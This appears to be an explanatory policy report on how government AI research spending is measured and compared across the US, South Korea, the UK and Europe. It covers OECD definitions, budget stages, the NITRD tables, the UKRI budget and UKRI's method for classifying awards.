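# Comparing government spending on AI research across countries

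## What a government AI research figure measures

Governments pay for research on artificial intelligence (AI) through science agencies, defence ministries, universities, public laboratories and, in some countries, investment funds. Analysts and politicians often compare this spending across countries, but there is no standard statistic for each country's total, so they use whatever figures they can find in budget documents, grant databases and press announcements.

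The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, sets the standards that national statisticians follow when they measure research. According to the OECD's *Measuring AI investment*, some of the AI figures in public use count money that a government or company has spent, while others count soft commitments, budget allocations or political plans that run over several years. Some cover only research, and others include wider uses of AI, including military ones.

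### What counts as research

The usual definition of research and development ("research" for short) comes from the Frascati Manual, the OECD's guide to measuring it. The manual's second chapter, *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015), defines research as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to find new uses for existing knowledge. To count as research, an activity must aim at new findings, rest on original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a plan and a budget, and lead to results that others could reproduce.

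Three kinds of work can count as research. Basic research has no particular application in view, while applied research has a practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new or better products and processes, and is harder to delimit because it has no sharp boundary with ordinary engineering. In the OECD's example of a fighter bomber, flight tests that integrate the aircraft into a wider combat system are mostly research, but building a trial batch for operational trials is not, regardless of its cost.

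Moving this boundary can change a national total by billions of dollars. From fiscal year 2016, the United States stopped counting the Defense Department's upgrades to systems already in the field. Federal research obligations fell from $128.8 billion in 2015 to $115.8 billion in 2016, according to *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024*, a publication of the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the US statistical agency for science. The new definition accounts for at least part of that drop.

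Machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, raises the same difficulty. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft supplement to the manual, goes through a machine-learning project stage by stage:

- Preparing data counts as research only when it is an integral and exclusive part of a research project.
- Building and training a model is in most cases experimental development at best, even if the people doing it call it research.
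- Evaluating or deploying a model may count, depending on what kind of uncertainty the work resolves.
- Monitoring and maintaining a finished system almost never counts.

The draft also raises the possibility that automation will turn much of this into routine work that no longer qualifies. The OECD published the final guidance under the same title in June 2025.

A tax office that buys a system for sorting returns may be spending on AI without spending on research. The same distinction affects AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm and consists partly of testing models. A government team that develops a new way of testing models is probably doing research as the Frascati Manual defines it, but a team that runs an established test on each new model may not be.

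### From budget to payment

Public money passes through several stages, and the amount can change at each. The manual's chapter on budgets, the OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), distinguishes seven: early forecasts, ministries' requests, the budget proposed to parliament, the budget that parliament first approves, the final budget after changes during the year, obligations, and expenditure. A commitment, meaning a sum that a government has promised, can come before all of these, in a strategy paper or a speech. The OECD also uses "committed" for money at the obligation stage.

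NCSES distinguishes four US budget terms. An authorization sets up a programme and may specify a spending level, but it provides no money. Budget authority, which usually comes from an appropriation by Congress, allows an agency to enter into grants and contracts up to a ceiling. Obligations are the orders placed and contracts awarded in a period, regardless of when payment is due. Outlays are the payments the agency makes.

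For fiscal year 2025 the US government had at least three research totals. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) gives an estimated funding level of $192.2 billion. Preliminary data in NCSES's *Federal obligations and outlays for research, experimental development, and R&D plant* show $198.7 billion obligated and $185.2 billion paid. (The first number comes from budget data and the other two from a survey of agencies, so timing may not explain the whole gap.)

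The difference between money obligated and money paid out can be much larger at a single agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology obligated $8.1 billion that year and paid out $2.8 billion, as large sums from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 reached the contract stage. The National Science Foundation paid out more than it obligated, $8.2 billion against $7.3 billion, presumably because it was still paying for awards from earlier years. Defence money often takes one or two years to get from appropriation to obligation, according to NCSES.

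### Why AI has no line in the official statistics

The official international statistic for public research budgets is government budget allocations for R&D, or GBARD. Statisticians compile it from budgets instead of asking laboratories what they spent, which is faster and lets them classify the money by the government's purpose. The OECD recommends fourteen purposes, called socio-economic objectives, including health, energy, agriculture, defence and the general advancement of knowledge. Statisticians file each sum under its primary purpose, so a defence ministry's funding for fuel cells to power remote military posts counts as defence rather than energy. AI has no category of its own because it is a technique that can serve any of the fourteen purposes. A health ministry's project on reading scans with machine learning would go under health, an army's project on recognising vehicles under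 defence, and a science agency's grant for the theory of learning algorithms under the advancement of knowledge. AI safety research has no category either, and nobody can work out its funding from the GBARD totals.

Sorting spending by subject would help only a little. The OECD has a separate list of research fields, but the nearest entry in the 2015 manual, "computer and information sciences", covers far more than AI and leaves out AI work in medicine or engineering. The OECD faced a similar problem with health, information technology and biotechnology in the 2002 edition. It had to cover them in a special annex because it could not produce figures for them from its standard classifications. Biotechnology has since gained entries in the list of fields.

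National budgets often don't list AI research separately. The US federal budget has no separate account even for research as a whole, as NCSES explains, and most of the money is included in general programme funding. To get an AI figure, analysts have to examine individual projects, as the OECD does in its Fundstat database, or estimate AI's share of a larger total.

### Six questions to ask of a figure

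A figure for government AI research spending depends on what its compilers choose to count. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried to establish which Chinese sums could fairly be compared with American ones. The team, from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, counted a sum only if it came from the central government, focused on AI, focused on research, and China was likely to actually provide it. Their criteria can be extended to any pair of countries as six questions.

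1. What counts as AI? The OECD reproduces three official definitions that do not coincide. Its own covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, names technologies, including text mining and speech recognition. A draft of the System of National Accounts, the world standard for economic statistics, refers to programs that emulate human recognition, reasoning and communication. There is also the choice between counting only work that advances AI and counting work that uses AI to study something else, such as proteins. The US government's AI category, for its part, leaves out projects that belong mainly to a neighbouring category such as robotics.

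2. What counts as research? A figure for AI "investment" is usually a different quantity. The OECD includes skills, data and computing hardware in its own measure of AI investment, alongside research.

3. Which levels and branches of government does it include? The OECD lets countries leave local government out of GBARD where the sums are minor or hard to collect. The NCSES survey of federal research funding does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency or the National Security Agency. Colvin and colleagues left defence out altogether, and they treated China's state-owned companies as businesses because they saw no workable way to decide how much of each company's spending was really the government's.

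4. Which funding instruments? Grants and contracts usually leave a record of who received how much for what. Block funding, which goes to a university or institute as a whole, has no project attached. Under the OECD rules GBARD excludes tax relief, and it excludes purchases of company shares too, on the ground that the government receives an asset in return. A loan counts only for the part that the government does not expect to get back.

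5. Which period? The US fiscal year starts in October and the Chinese one in January, which is a small matter. Multi-year sums do more damage. GBARD records a project in the year or years in which it is budgeted, whenever the work takes place, so a five-year project that parliament funds in one go produces one very large year and four empty ones.

6. Was the money planned or spent? The OECD suggests that final GBARD data rest on the final voted budget, but it does not insist, and some countries report outlays or obligations instead. (The OECD keeps a database of these national peculiarities.) Colvin and colleagues grade each sum as actual, estimated, budgeted or aspirational. The lowest grade is for announcements of doubtful reliability, such as money for a programme that does not exist yet, or a ceiling on what a programme might spend over its whole life.

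Currency conversion comes on top of all this, and it is worth doing only when the two sums describe roughly the same thing.

### The Tianjin fund

In May 2018 the Chinese city of Tianjin announced funds worth 100 billion yuan for the AI industry, which China Daily converted to $15.7 billion. Colvin and colleagues describe an unfavourable comparison between this figure, given as $15 billion, and past US federal spending on AI research. They add that uneven comparisons like this have in some cases alarmed American policy makers.

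The two sums have very little in common. Tianjin is a municipality, so its American counterpart would be a state or city government. The money was for industry, including robots, hardware and software, with 30 billion yuan set aside for intelligent devices and for upgrading traditional industries. Much of that would fail the Frascati tests. The total was a planned amount that no one had paid out, and it did not refer to any one year. It was also not all public money. According to Chayora's *Tianjin city in China eyes US$16 billion fund for AI work*, a repost of a news story, the city meant to raise it from financial organisations in China and abroad and from private companies.

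The effects of these differences multiply. As a hypothetical example, if the city had supplied half of the money, spread it over ten years and spent a fifth of it on research, annual public research spending would be about $157 million, one hundredth of the headline figure.

Two similar funds give some idea of how long announced money takes to arrive. Alongside the AI funds, Tianjin promised 10 billion yuan over five years for smart manufacturing. The government had delivered 3.64 billion yuan by 2019, according to China Daily's *Tianjin invests in intelligent technology to boost economy* (2020), an advertorial unlikely to understate the amount. Shanghai announced an AI fund of about 100 billion yuan in September 2018, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai to set up multi-billion-dollar fund to develop AI* (2018). The fund that opened there the following August started at 10 billion yuan, with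 plans to reach 100 billion. *Shanghai launches AI investment fund* (He, 2019) lists both state-owned companies and private equity firms among its leaders.

None of this makes Chinese public spending on AI research small. The Tianjin number simply cannot settle the matter in either direction.

This case is also unusually easy to judge, because the comparison fails on almost every count. More often, two figures differ on one or two of the six questions, and someone has to judge whether the difference is big enough to invalidate the comparison or can be corrected for. The question is which comparisons of government spending are still valid after that judgement, first for AI research as a whole and then for AI safety research, where funders also disagree about what belongs to the field.

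## Countries that publish an official AI research figure

The United States publishes an official figure for government AI research, broken down by agency. South Korea also publishes an amount for AI research, along with a government-wide AI budget that is about four times as large and covers much besides research. Neither government designed its figure for international comparison, and the American figure is hard to compare even from one year to the next.

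### How US agencies sort their money

The US figure comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which has coordinated federal computing research since Congress set it up in 1991. Agencies report their budgets to NITRD under broad subject headings called Program Component Areas, such as robotics, cybersecurity or large-scale data management. These figures go to Congress as a supplement to the president's budget.

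The National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies, made AI a separate Program Component Area (PCA) in its *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019). The area covers research that helps computers perform tasks "that have traditionally required human intelligence", including machine learning, computer vision, language processing, decision support and autonomous systems. It also covers new applications of these techniques, but only "where not principally covered by other PCAs".

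Under that last clause, research counts as AI only if it doesn't belong in another category. Research on robots goes under robotics, even if the robots use machine vision. AI that supports cybersecurity research goes under cybersecurity, but research on security problems peculiar to AI, such as ways to exploit flaws in an AI system's goals, counts as AI. Work on chips optimised for neural networks also counts as AI, while general work on brain-inspired computing goes under high-capability computing.

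The rule keeps agencies from counting the same dollar twice in the NITRD total, but it leaves some AI work listed under other areas. NITRD therefore also asks agencies to report the AI work in those areas. For fiscal 2020, agencies requested $654.4 million in the AI area, which NITRD calls "Core AI", and $319.1 million for AI work in other areas, which it calls "AI Crosscut". The total, $973.5 million, is 49% larger than the AI area alone. Both figures are official, and a news story or speech may quote either one as the US government's AI research budget.

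The difference varies by agency. The National Science Foundation reported about half of its $487.6 million in other areas, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, reported all of its $202.5 million in the AI area. It seems unlikely that NIH had no AI work in data analysis or medical computing that year, and it later reported most of its AI money in such areas.

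In *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*, Colvin, Babou and colleagues (2019) counted NITRD among the sources of the best data on federal AI research. That is fair because agencies report annual research budgets under a common scheme, which most AI figures lack. However, both the scheme and how agencies report under it have changed since 2019. The same group later applied the US definition to Chinese grants.

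### Defence

In the fiscal 2020 table, the entries for AI funding at the Defense Department and its research agency, DARPA, are blank, with a note that the figures are not publicly available. Elsewhere, the same supplement states that the two reported no AI investments, although it lists DARPA's AI Next programme and the department's Joint AI Center among the government's key AI efforts.

NITRD's published figure left out defence spending on AI, which was probably about as large. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, put defence AI investment at nearly $1 billion in a September 2019 speech (Federal Budget IQ, 2019). That sum covered DARPA, the Joint AI Center and Project Maven, a military programme that uses AI to analyse imagery. Some of it paid for deploying AI, so adding the full amount to NITRD's figure would overstate research spending.

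By fiscal 2023 the table included the Defense Department and DARPA. In fiscal 2024 they accounted for $805.6 million, about a fifth of the total. NITRD's website still describes the series as "nondefense", although the table now includes defence. It is also unclear how much defence AI research the table covers. The White House announced $459 million of AI research at DARPA for fiscal 2021, but NITRD shows only $334.9 million for the agency in 2023. DARPA may have cut its AI work or counted it more narrowly. The National Security Agency and IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, take part in NITRD, but the latest tables list no money for either.

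These changes affect estimates of how fast US spending has grown. Agencies requested $3,316.1 million for fiscal 2025, 3.4 times the request for 2020, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024). But $676.1 million of that came from the Defense Department and DARPA, and without it the 2025 request is 2.7 times the 2020 figure. Another $807.7 million was AI work that NIH reported outside the AI area, where it had reported none for 2020. Excluding that too lowers the ratio to 1.9. Some of the NIH money may be for new work, so the like-for-like ratio is probably between 1.9 and 2.7.

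### The newest US figures

The newest figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request*, published in May 2026. It gives separate figures for the AI area and for AI work in other areas, and the totals below are the sums of the two.

| Fiscal year | Stage | AI area ($ million) | AI work in other areas ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
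|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Actual | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 |
| 2025 | Estimate | 2,357.4 | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 |
| 2026 | Request | 1,834.0 | 988.8 | 2,822.8 |

Even the "actual" column shows final budget authority, not outlays.

The table's 2025 figure rests on what Congress enacted, while the 2026 figure is what the president requested. The National Science and Technology Council gives this difference as one reason for the apparent cut of a third, since final amounts in high-priority fields tend to exceed requests, and also cites efforts to find savings. The request for 2026 is only 15% lower than the request for 2025. It favoured work whose main subject is AI. At the National Science Foundation, it would have cut the AI area by 25%, compared with 57% for all NITRD computing research. According to the supplement, the 2026 numbers may differ from final spending once Congress has passed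 its own budget.

A bigger problem is that the figure for a single year can change by almost a billion dollars between editions. In November 2024 the National Science and Technology Council put AI research for fiscal 2024 at $2,977.5 million enacted, plus $35.7 million in supplemental funds. Eighteen months later the figure for the same year was $3,911.3 million, 30% more than the earlier total. The National Science Foundation, NIH and the Department of Energy (excluding its nuclear security arm) account for nearly three quarters of the increase.

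Part of this may well be real money, as agencies moved funds to AI during the year. But the NIH figures suggest that a change in the share of spending counted as AI also contributed. In the November 2024 edition, AI makes up 30.5% of NIH's budget for large-scale data management in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In the May 2026 edition, the share is 40.3% in all three years shown. The data management budget for 2024 hardly changed between the editions (from $1,310.6 million to $1,328.4 million), but the AI part of it grew by a third, to $535.2 million. The AI shares in the other areas are similarly constant.

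The most likely explanation is that NIH estimates one AI share for each area and applies it to every year in the edition. That would be a reasonable way to save work, but it would make a large part of the official US total an estimate. NIH accounted for $979.8 million of the $1,674.3 million of AI work in other areas in 2024. The figure for the AI area is less affected because NIH is a much smaller part of it, but it leaves out more AI work.

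The publication still appears, but it now comes out later. The fiscal 2020 edition appeared in September 2019, just before that fiscal year began. The 2026 edition appeared a year after the budget it supplements, when the fiscal year was more than half over. NITRD's online table still ends with the request for 2025.

NITRD's definition for fiscal 2022 still had the residual clause. NITRD revised its definitions for 2023, and the description of the AI area in the 2026 supplement omits the clause and refers instead to aims such as US "global dominance in AI". The supplement still lists AI work in programmes that are mainly about something else, so agencies still seem to sort projects by their main subject. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended in December 2024 that NITRD make its areas more useful for budget reporting, according to ExecutiveGov (2024), but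 the 2026 edition has the same twelve areas as the previous one.

None of them is AI safety. The 2026 description of the AI area mentions research on making AI systems more interpretable and controllable, but gives no amount for it.

### South Korea's two figures

In August 2025 a South Korean presidential panel approved a 2026 research budget of 35.3 trillion won, up 19.3% from the year before. According to MLex's *South Korea sets sharp rise in 2026 R&D funding* (2025), the budget includes 2.3 trillion won for AI-related research (about $1.65 billion at the report's exchange rate), slightly more than twice the 2025 amount.

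South Korea distributes research money more centrally than the United States. The Ministry of Science and ICT allocates most of it, 30.1 trillion won for 2026. A presidential advisory council then reviews the allocation and the finance ministry settles it, according to Asia Business Daily. The science ministry therefore probably does most of the deciding about what counts as AI-related, at least for its part of the budget, whereas in the United States each agency classifies its own programmes.

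The better-known number is much larger. In his budget speech, President Lee Jae Myung proposed spending 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Of this, 7.5 trillion won was for talent and infrastructure and 2.6 trillion for the adoption of AI in industry, daily life and the public sector, according to ANKASAM's *South Korea triples AI spending in 2026 budget plan*. The breakdown has no separate line for research, so any research spending is included in these two categories.

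By December the amount was 9.9 trillion won, or $6.7 billion. MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) links it to plans for a national AI computing centre and 260,000 advanced graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. The science ministry has about half of the money. The trade and industry ministry has 17% and the ministry for small businesses 9%, according to National AI Strategy Committee figures in Digital Today (2026). The small-business ministry may fund some research, but much of its AI work is likely to be support for companies that want to use AI.

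South Korea's AI budget is 9.9 trillion won. If that includes all of the 2.3 trillion won for AI research, research makes up a little under a quarter of the budget. This share is rough because the research figure comes from the August plan and the total comes from the later budget.

On 1 September 2026, South Korea's cabinet approved a 2027 budget plan that would raise total research spending again, to 39.5 trillion won (Money Today, 2026). AI is a priority in the plan, both in research and in other government projects. Until the government publishes a separate AI research figure for 2027, the 2.3 trillion won for 2026 is the better figure to use. Scaling it up in line with total research spending would be a guess, because AI research more than doubled in the 2026 plan while the total rose by a fifth.

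### Why the figures do not make a ranking

Whether South Korea or the United States has the larger figure for 2026 depends on what is counted. South Korea's whole AI budget is 2.4 times the US request for AI research. But the US request is about 70% larger than South Korea's budget for AI-related research alone. Counting only the AI area of the US table reduces that difference to about 11%.

| Official figure for 2026 | Amount | Stage | Obstacle to comparison |
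|---|---|---|---|
| US, AI area only | $1.83 billion | President's request | Omits AI work that agencies file under other areas |
| US, AI work in all areas | $2.82 billion | President's request | Includes some computing facilities and training, and some apparent estimates |
| South Korea, AI-related research | 2.3 trillion won (about $1.65 billion) | Government plan of August 2025 | Follows South Korea's own view of what is AI-related |
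| South Korea, all AI projects | 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) | Budget allocation | Includes infrastructure, talent and adoption |

The best match is probably between South Korea's AI-related research and AI work in all areas of the US table, as both seem meant to include research that is only partly about AI. The match is still loose, partly because the US request includes $636.1 million from the Defense Department (which the supplement calls the Department of War) and DARPA. If the South Korean figure leaves out military research, the fairer US amount is $2.19 billion, and the American lead falls to about a third. The US total is also not purely research. In fiscal 2024 it included $204.7 million under computing infrastructure and applications and $51.1 million under education and workforce. All of these comparisons use market exchange rates, and using purchasing power parity, which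 allows for what money buys in each country, would change the result again.

A ranking by the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs shows the errors that can result from skipping these steps. It puts AI at more than 1.4% of South Korea's national budget, 1.2% of the US budget, at most 0.34% of Germany's and less than 0.02% of the Czech Republic's. The Korean share is based on the proposed 10.1 trillion won. The Czech ministry attributes all of it to South Korea's science ministry, which received only about half of the final amount. The US share is harder to explain. It cannot refer to the official US figure for AI research, because the federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year and 1.2% of that is about $84 billion, some twenty times NITRD's estimate for 2025.

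Japan and Canada also announce public money for AI, but their totals need the same scrutiny before being added to such a list. A multi-year package that mainly funds computing capacity is comparable with South Korea's 9.9 trillion won once converted to an annual amount, while only a yearly sum for research is comparable with NITRD's figure.

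## The United Kingdom and the rest of Europe: research totals without an AI line

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the American table of AI research by agency. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes an annual total for government research but no figure for AI. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, has an AI line in its budget, but it leaves out much of the AI research the government pays for. European Union statistics have much the same gap as British ones.

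### The annual survey

The UK government spent £20.4 billion on research in the financial year 2024 to 2025, up 11.6% from the year before, according to ONS's *Research and development expenditure by the UK government* (2026). To calculate this net figure, ONS adds up what government bodies spend on their own research and on research they buy or fund elsewhere, then subtracts any money they receive for research. Without the subtraction, money that one department paid another for research would count twice.

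ONS's *Research and development expenditure by the UK government QMI* (2026) explains that the data come from a spreadsheet sent to about 140 departments, agencies and other public bodies. ONS tries to reach every government body that performs or funds research, so there is no sampling error. But each body has to apply the Frascati definition to its own work, which can change the total. After a review of the Ministry of Defence's method, its reported research spending for 2019 fell, and ONS warns that defence figures before and after that point are not strictly comparable.

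ONS has divided the total in several ways, none of which isolates AI. It gives amounts for each type of funder and for basic research, applied research and experimental development. It has also sorted the money by subject area, with health at 22% in *Research and development expenditure by the UK government* (2020). ONS's *UK Government Expenditure on Science, Engineering and Technology* (2015) describes a further split by the government's primary purpose, which can be general research, government services, policy research or technology support. All defence research goes under government services, whatever its subject.

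ONS guidance requires departments to report their spending on in-house research, their purchases of outside research, the funding they receive and their staff numbers. It does not mention AI, so ONS would probably have to add a question to get an AI total. Even then, the total would leave out the UK's £1.2 billion contribution to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and to the Copernicus Earth observation programme, because ONS has only overall totals for that contribution.

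The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) also gives a figure of £20.4 billion, but this is the amount the government committed to research and innovation for 2025-26 in its Autumn Budget of 2024. The ONS survey figure is reported spending from the year before, and the two seem to match by coincidence.

### The minister's £2.5 billion

In 2023 Matt Hancock, a former health secretary, asked the government how much it planned to spend across all departments on each of five critical technologies in the coming financial year. For AI, the research minister Andrew Griffith replied with past spending, writing that the government had "spent over £2.5bn on AI since 2014".

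PublicTechnology, a news site that covers government IT, worked this out as about a quarter of a billion pounds a year. The arithmetic is right, but the answer as reported doesn't define AI, list the departments or give yearly amounts. The total could include research grants, doctoral training, computing equipment, help for start-ups or software for public services. PublicTechnology describes it as spending on "artificial intelligence systems", which suggests systems that departments bought and used, but someone looking for a research figure could just as easily read it as grants to universities.

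The same answer gives £2.5 billion for quantum technologies, but the government had announced that amount for the next ten years, whereas the AI figure is for money already spent. The two amounts therefore don't show that the government gave both technologies equal priority.

### UKRI's £1.6 billion

In February 2026 the UK government announced that UKRI would spend a record £1.6 billion on AI over four years. The figure comes from UKRI's budget for 2026 to 2030, which allocates £1,584 million of its £38.6 billion to AI. The AI money is split between two parts of the budget, one for government priorities and one for supporting innovative companies.

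| Financial year | Government priorities (£ million) | Innovative companies (£ million) | AI total (£ million) | Share of UKRI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | 143 | 101 | 244 | 2.6% |
| 2027–28 | 254 | 109 | 363 | 3.8% |
| 2028–29 | 340 | 115 | 455 | 4.6% |
| 2029–30 | 397 | 127 | 524 | 5.2% |
| Four years | 1,133 | 452 | 1,584 | 4.1% |

(The yearly amounts do not add up exactly because UKRI rounds them.)

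The average is £396 million a year, but planned spending more than doubles between the first year and the last. £244 million is therefore the better figure to compare with another country's 2026 budget.

This is much more useful than the minister's answer because it gives years, amounts and a named funder. It still isn't a total for AI research, or even for UKRI's AI research. The government's press release, *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, describes it as money "directly targeted at the AI sector" and says it "sits alongside significant additional AI investment woven through the broader UKRI budget".

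UKRI plans to spend £14.5 billion on what it calls curiosity-driven research, where the government does not choose the topic. Of this, £8.9 billion is mostly block funding for English universities, which can use some of it for AI without telling UKRI in advance. Another £1.2 billion goes to projects that researchers propose to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the part of UKRI that funds most computer science. If, hypothetically, 5% of the curiosity-driven budget paid for AI research, that would add £724 million, nearly half the amount in the AI line. UKRI separately counts £750 million for a national supercomputing service in Edinburgh, which some AI researchers will presumably use.

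Some of the £1.6 billion may not be research. The £452 million for companies comes from a budget that helps firms start, grow and stay in the UK. Using such a grant to build a new kind of model could count as experimental development, but using it to sell an existing product would not.

The line also includes work that UKRI will carry out for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and UKRI warns that these amounts may change. Adding the UKRI line to a separate figure for DSIT's AI programmes could therefore count some of the money twice.

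Part of UKRI's AI funding is probably for work already under way and so unavailable for new projects. In early 2025 UKRI estimated that existing commitments would take up 84% of its 2026-27 budget if that budget grew by 2% a year, according to the National Audit Office. The estimate covers all of UKRI's spending, and the budget has since changed.

UKRI calls the new budgets a guide that may not match what it finally spends. It also says they cannot be directly compared with its earlier budgets, because it has reorganised its funding around goals instead of research councils. The difference between £250 million a year before 2023 and almost £400 million a year after 2026 therefore can't be used to measure growth in spending. Some of the increase may be real, but the two figures have different funders and definitions.

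*Government R&D expenditure grows as the balance shifts* (Rathbone, 2026) reports that UKRI's share of government research spending, excluding contributions to the EU budget, fell from 42% in 2019 to 36% in 2024. The Ministry of Defence's share rose from 8.3% to 16% over the same period. If defence AI research grew along with the rest of the defence budget, a UKRI-only figure would miss more AI research now than it did in 2019.

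The allocation has no line for safety. The AI strategy that UKRI published in February 2026 lists "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of its six priorities, but the announcement gives no amount for it.

### Gateway to Research

Another way to get a UK figure is to start from individual grants. UKRI publishes records of 170,000 projects in a free online database called Gateway to Research, which goes back to 2006. Most records have a title, an abstract, dates, the lead organisation and an amount. Few governments make this kind of award-level data so easy to get, but adding up the amounts does not give annual spending. The UKRI guide to the database explains why:

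- The amount is usually what UKRI committed when it approved the project, and the project may draw on it for years afterwards. For in-house projects it is spending to date, so a simple total mixes the two.
- When a project moves to another university, the old record keeps the full amount and the new one shows what was left. Adding them counts the remainder twice.
- For business grants, the database shows both the cost of the project and the public contribution. In UKRI's example, a company with a project costing £222,196 gets a grant of £155,538.
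- UKRI withholds 3.6% of projects because it has marked them as not for publication or has yet to identify the funder.

The database also leaves out Research England, the part of UKRI that gives English universities their block funding, so even a perfect search would miss any AI research supported by that money. The table below compares the main parts of the £20.4 billion with what the database covers.

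| Funder or programme | Net research spending, 2024 (£ billion) | In Gateway to Research? |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI, without Research England | 6.8 | Mostly, where the money goes to projects |
| Civil departments | 5.8 | Only some programmes that UKRI manages for them |
| Higher education funding bodies | 3.4 | No Research England data |
| Ministry of Defence | 3.1 | No |
| Horizon Europe and Copernicus | 1.2 | No |

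The database covers at most about a third of government research spending, plus any spending UKRI manages for other departments. Some of the missing departments may publish their own grant records, but an analyst would have to find them and convert them to the same format.

The records come with subject classifications, but UKRI says these follow no common standard and advises against using them for trends across funders. Analysts therefore have to identify AI projects from titles and abstracts. The OECD does this in Fundstat by searching for keywords, while UKRI has tried a different method.

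### How UKRI sorts its awards by theme

*The implementation of a sentence transformer to classify UKRI awards* (UKRI, 2024) describes UKRI's six-step method for finding the awards that belong to a theme. A sentence transformer is a language model that turns a passage of text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, even if they have no words in common.

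1. UKRI runs the text of every award through the model, including the title, the abstract and, where available, a technical summary and a statement of expected impact. The model can read only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and 67% of the awards are longer. UKRI splits these into pieces, drops any piece shorter than 100 tokens and averages the vectors of the rest.
2. Experts agree on a list of keywords for the theme, and the model turns the whole list into one vector.
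3. A program compares each award's vector with the keyword vector and gives the award a score called cosine similarity. The score can run from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match.
4. UKRI divides the range of scores into ten equal bands and picks three awards at random from each. Experts decide which of these 30 awards belong to the theme.
5. A logistic regression estimates how the probability of belonging rises with the score. If *p* is the probability and *s* the score, the model is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*s*. The threshold is the score at which *p* is one half, which is −β₀/β₁.
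6. Experts label another 30 awards, all with scores within 0.05 of that threshold. A second regression on these gives the final threshold, and every award above it counts.

UKRI uses the second sample to devote half of the experts' effort to awards close to the boundary of space research. Most awards are easy to judge, and asking experts about a cancer trial, for example, does very little to locate that boundary.

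UKRI uses space as its example theme. Experts expanded an initial list of eight keywords to 37, and UKRI scored 29,032 awards with spending between 2020-21 and 2022-23. It first set the threshold at 0.667 and eventually settled on 0.646, which gave 744 awards and £341.2 million of spending over three years. UKRI calls the spending figure illustrative, not official. A keyword search would have missed 104 of the 744 awards because they contained none of the keywords, but UKRI did not check how many of the 104 are about space.

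UKRI then tested how much the threshold depends on its choices. It removed about a quarter of the keywords, shuffled their order, doubled the number of labelled awards and changed two other settings. Each change moved the threshold by 0.5% or 1%, so UKRI used an uncertainty of ±1%.

The funding total is much less precise than the threshold. Moving the threshold by 1% gives anything from £290.6 million to £446.8 million, or between 15% less and 31% more than the central figure. The range extends further upwards because awards are more common at lower scores, so lowering the threshold slightly adds many more awards than raising it slightly removes. There are 184 awards with scores between 0.647 and 0.657, and 327 in the band just below.

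The real uncertainty is probably wider still. UKRI changed one setting at a time, and two changes in the same direction could add up. Thirty awards are also a small sample for choosing the final threshold. More importantly, UKRI did not measure the method's recall (the share of true cases it finds) or its false-positive rate (the share of other awards it wrongly includes). UKRI says that comparing methods across many themes would take too many resources, and that even experts disagree about what belongs to a theme. Both points are true, but labelling a few hundred awards on a single theme would have given rough estimates of recall and the false-positive rate.

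### Would it work for AI?

The National Audit Office reports that UKRI uses the method to track five priority technologies chosen by the National Science and Technology Council, a British body unrelated to the White House council of the same name. AI is one of the five critical technologies in the government's science framework, so UKRI very likely has an AI estimate for its own awards. Anyone using such an estimate would need to know its keywords, threshold and range.

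AI is also a harder theme than space. UKRI found that the method can work poorly when a topic is too broad, and suggests splitting the topic and running each part separately. For AI, this could mean separate runs for machine learning, computer vision and language processing, then a check for awards that appear in more than one.

Another difficulty is that an award counts either in full or not at all. If a £2 million biology project spends £200,000 on a machine-learning model for sorting images of cells, the AI figure goes up by £2 million or by nothing, depending on how the abstract describes the work. Some astronomy projects must raise the same problem in the space example, but AI is a tool that almost any field can use. For such projects, the US government asks agencies to report the AI part of their work in other areas, which also seems to involve a good deal of estimation.

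Missing or short descriptions could also distort the trend. About a quarter of UKRI awards have no description or one of fewer than 30 words. The National Audit Office gives a lower figure, around 15% without a full description, and says these are mostly smaller, older grants. The classifier will tend to miss awards with little or no text. If it misses more of the older ones, AI spending in earlier years will look too low and growth since then too fast.

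UKRI has since hired Digital Science to classify its applications and awards automatically, for about £1.26 million before tax, according to its contract notice *DDaT25039* (2025). One purpose is to answer parliamentary questions about what UKRI has funded in a given area. The £2.5 billion figure came from an answer to such a question. The notice lists seven classification systems, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and several for health research, but none specifically for AI. The most promising for identifying AI spending is Fields of Research. If this is the Australian and New Zealand scheme of that name, it has separate groups for artificial intelligence and machine learning, and UKRI could report an amount for each. Such a figure would be closer to the "AI area" in the US table than to the wider total, because a medical project that uses AI may well be classified under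 medicine.

### Eurostat, Germany and France

Eurostat publishes GBARD for European Union members and sorts it by the same fourteen purposes as the OECD, so it has no heading for AI either. A separate heading covers general university funds, the block funding that governments pay to universities. Eurostat's scheme can divide these funds by field, such as natural sciences or engineering, but the fields are too broad to isolate AI spending.

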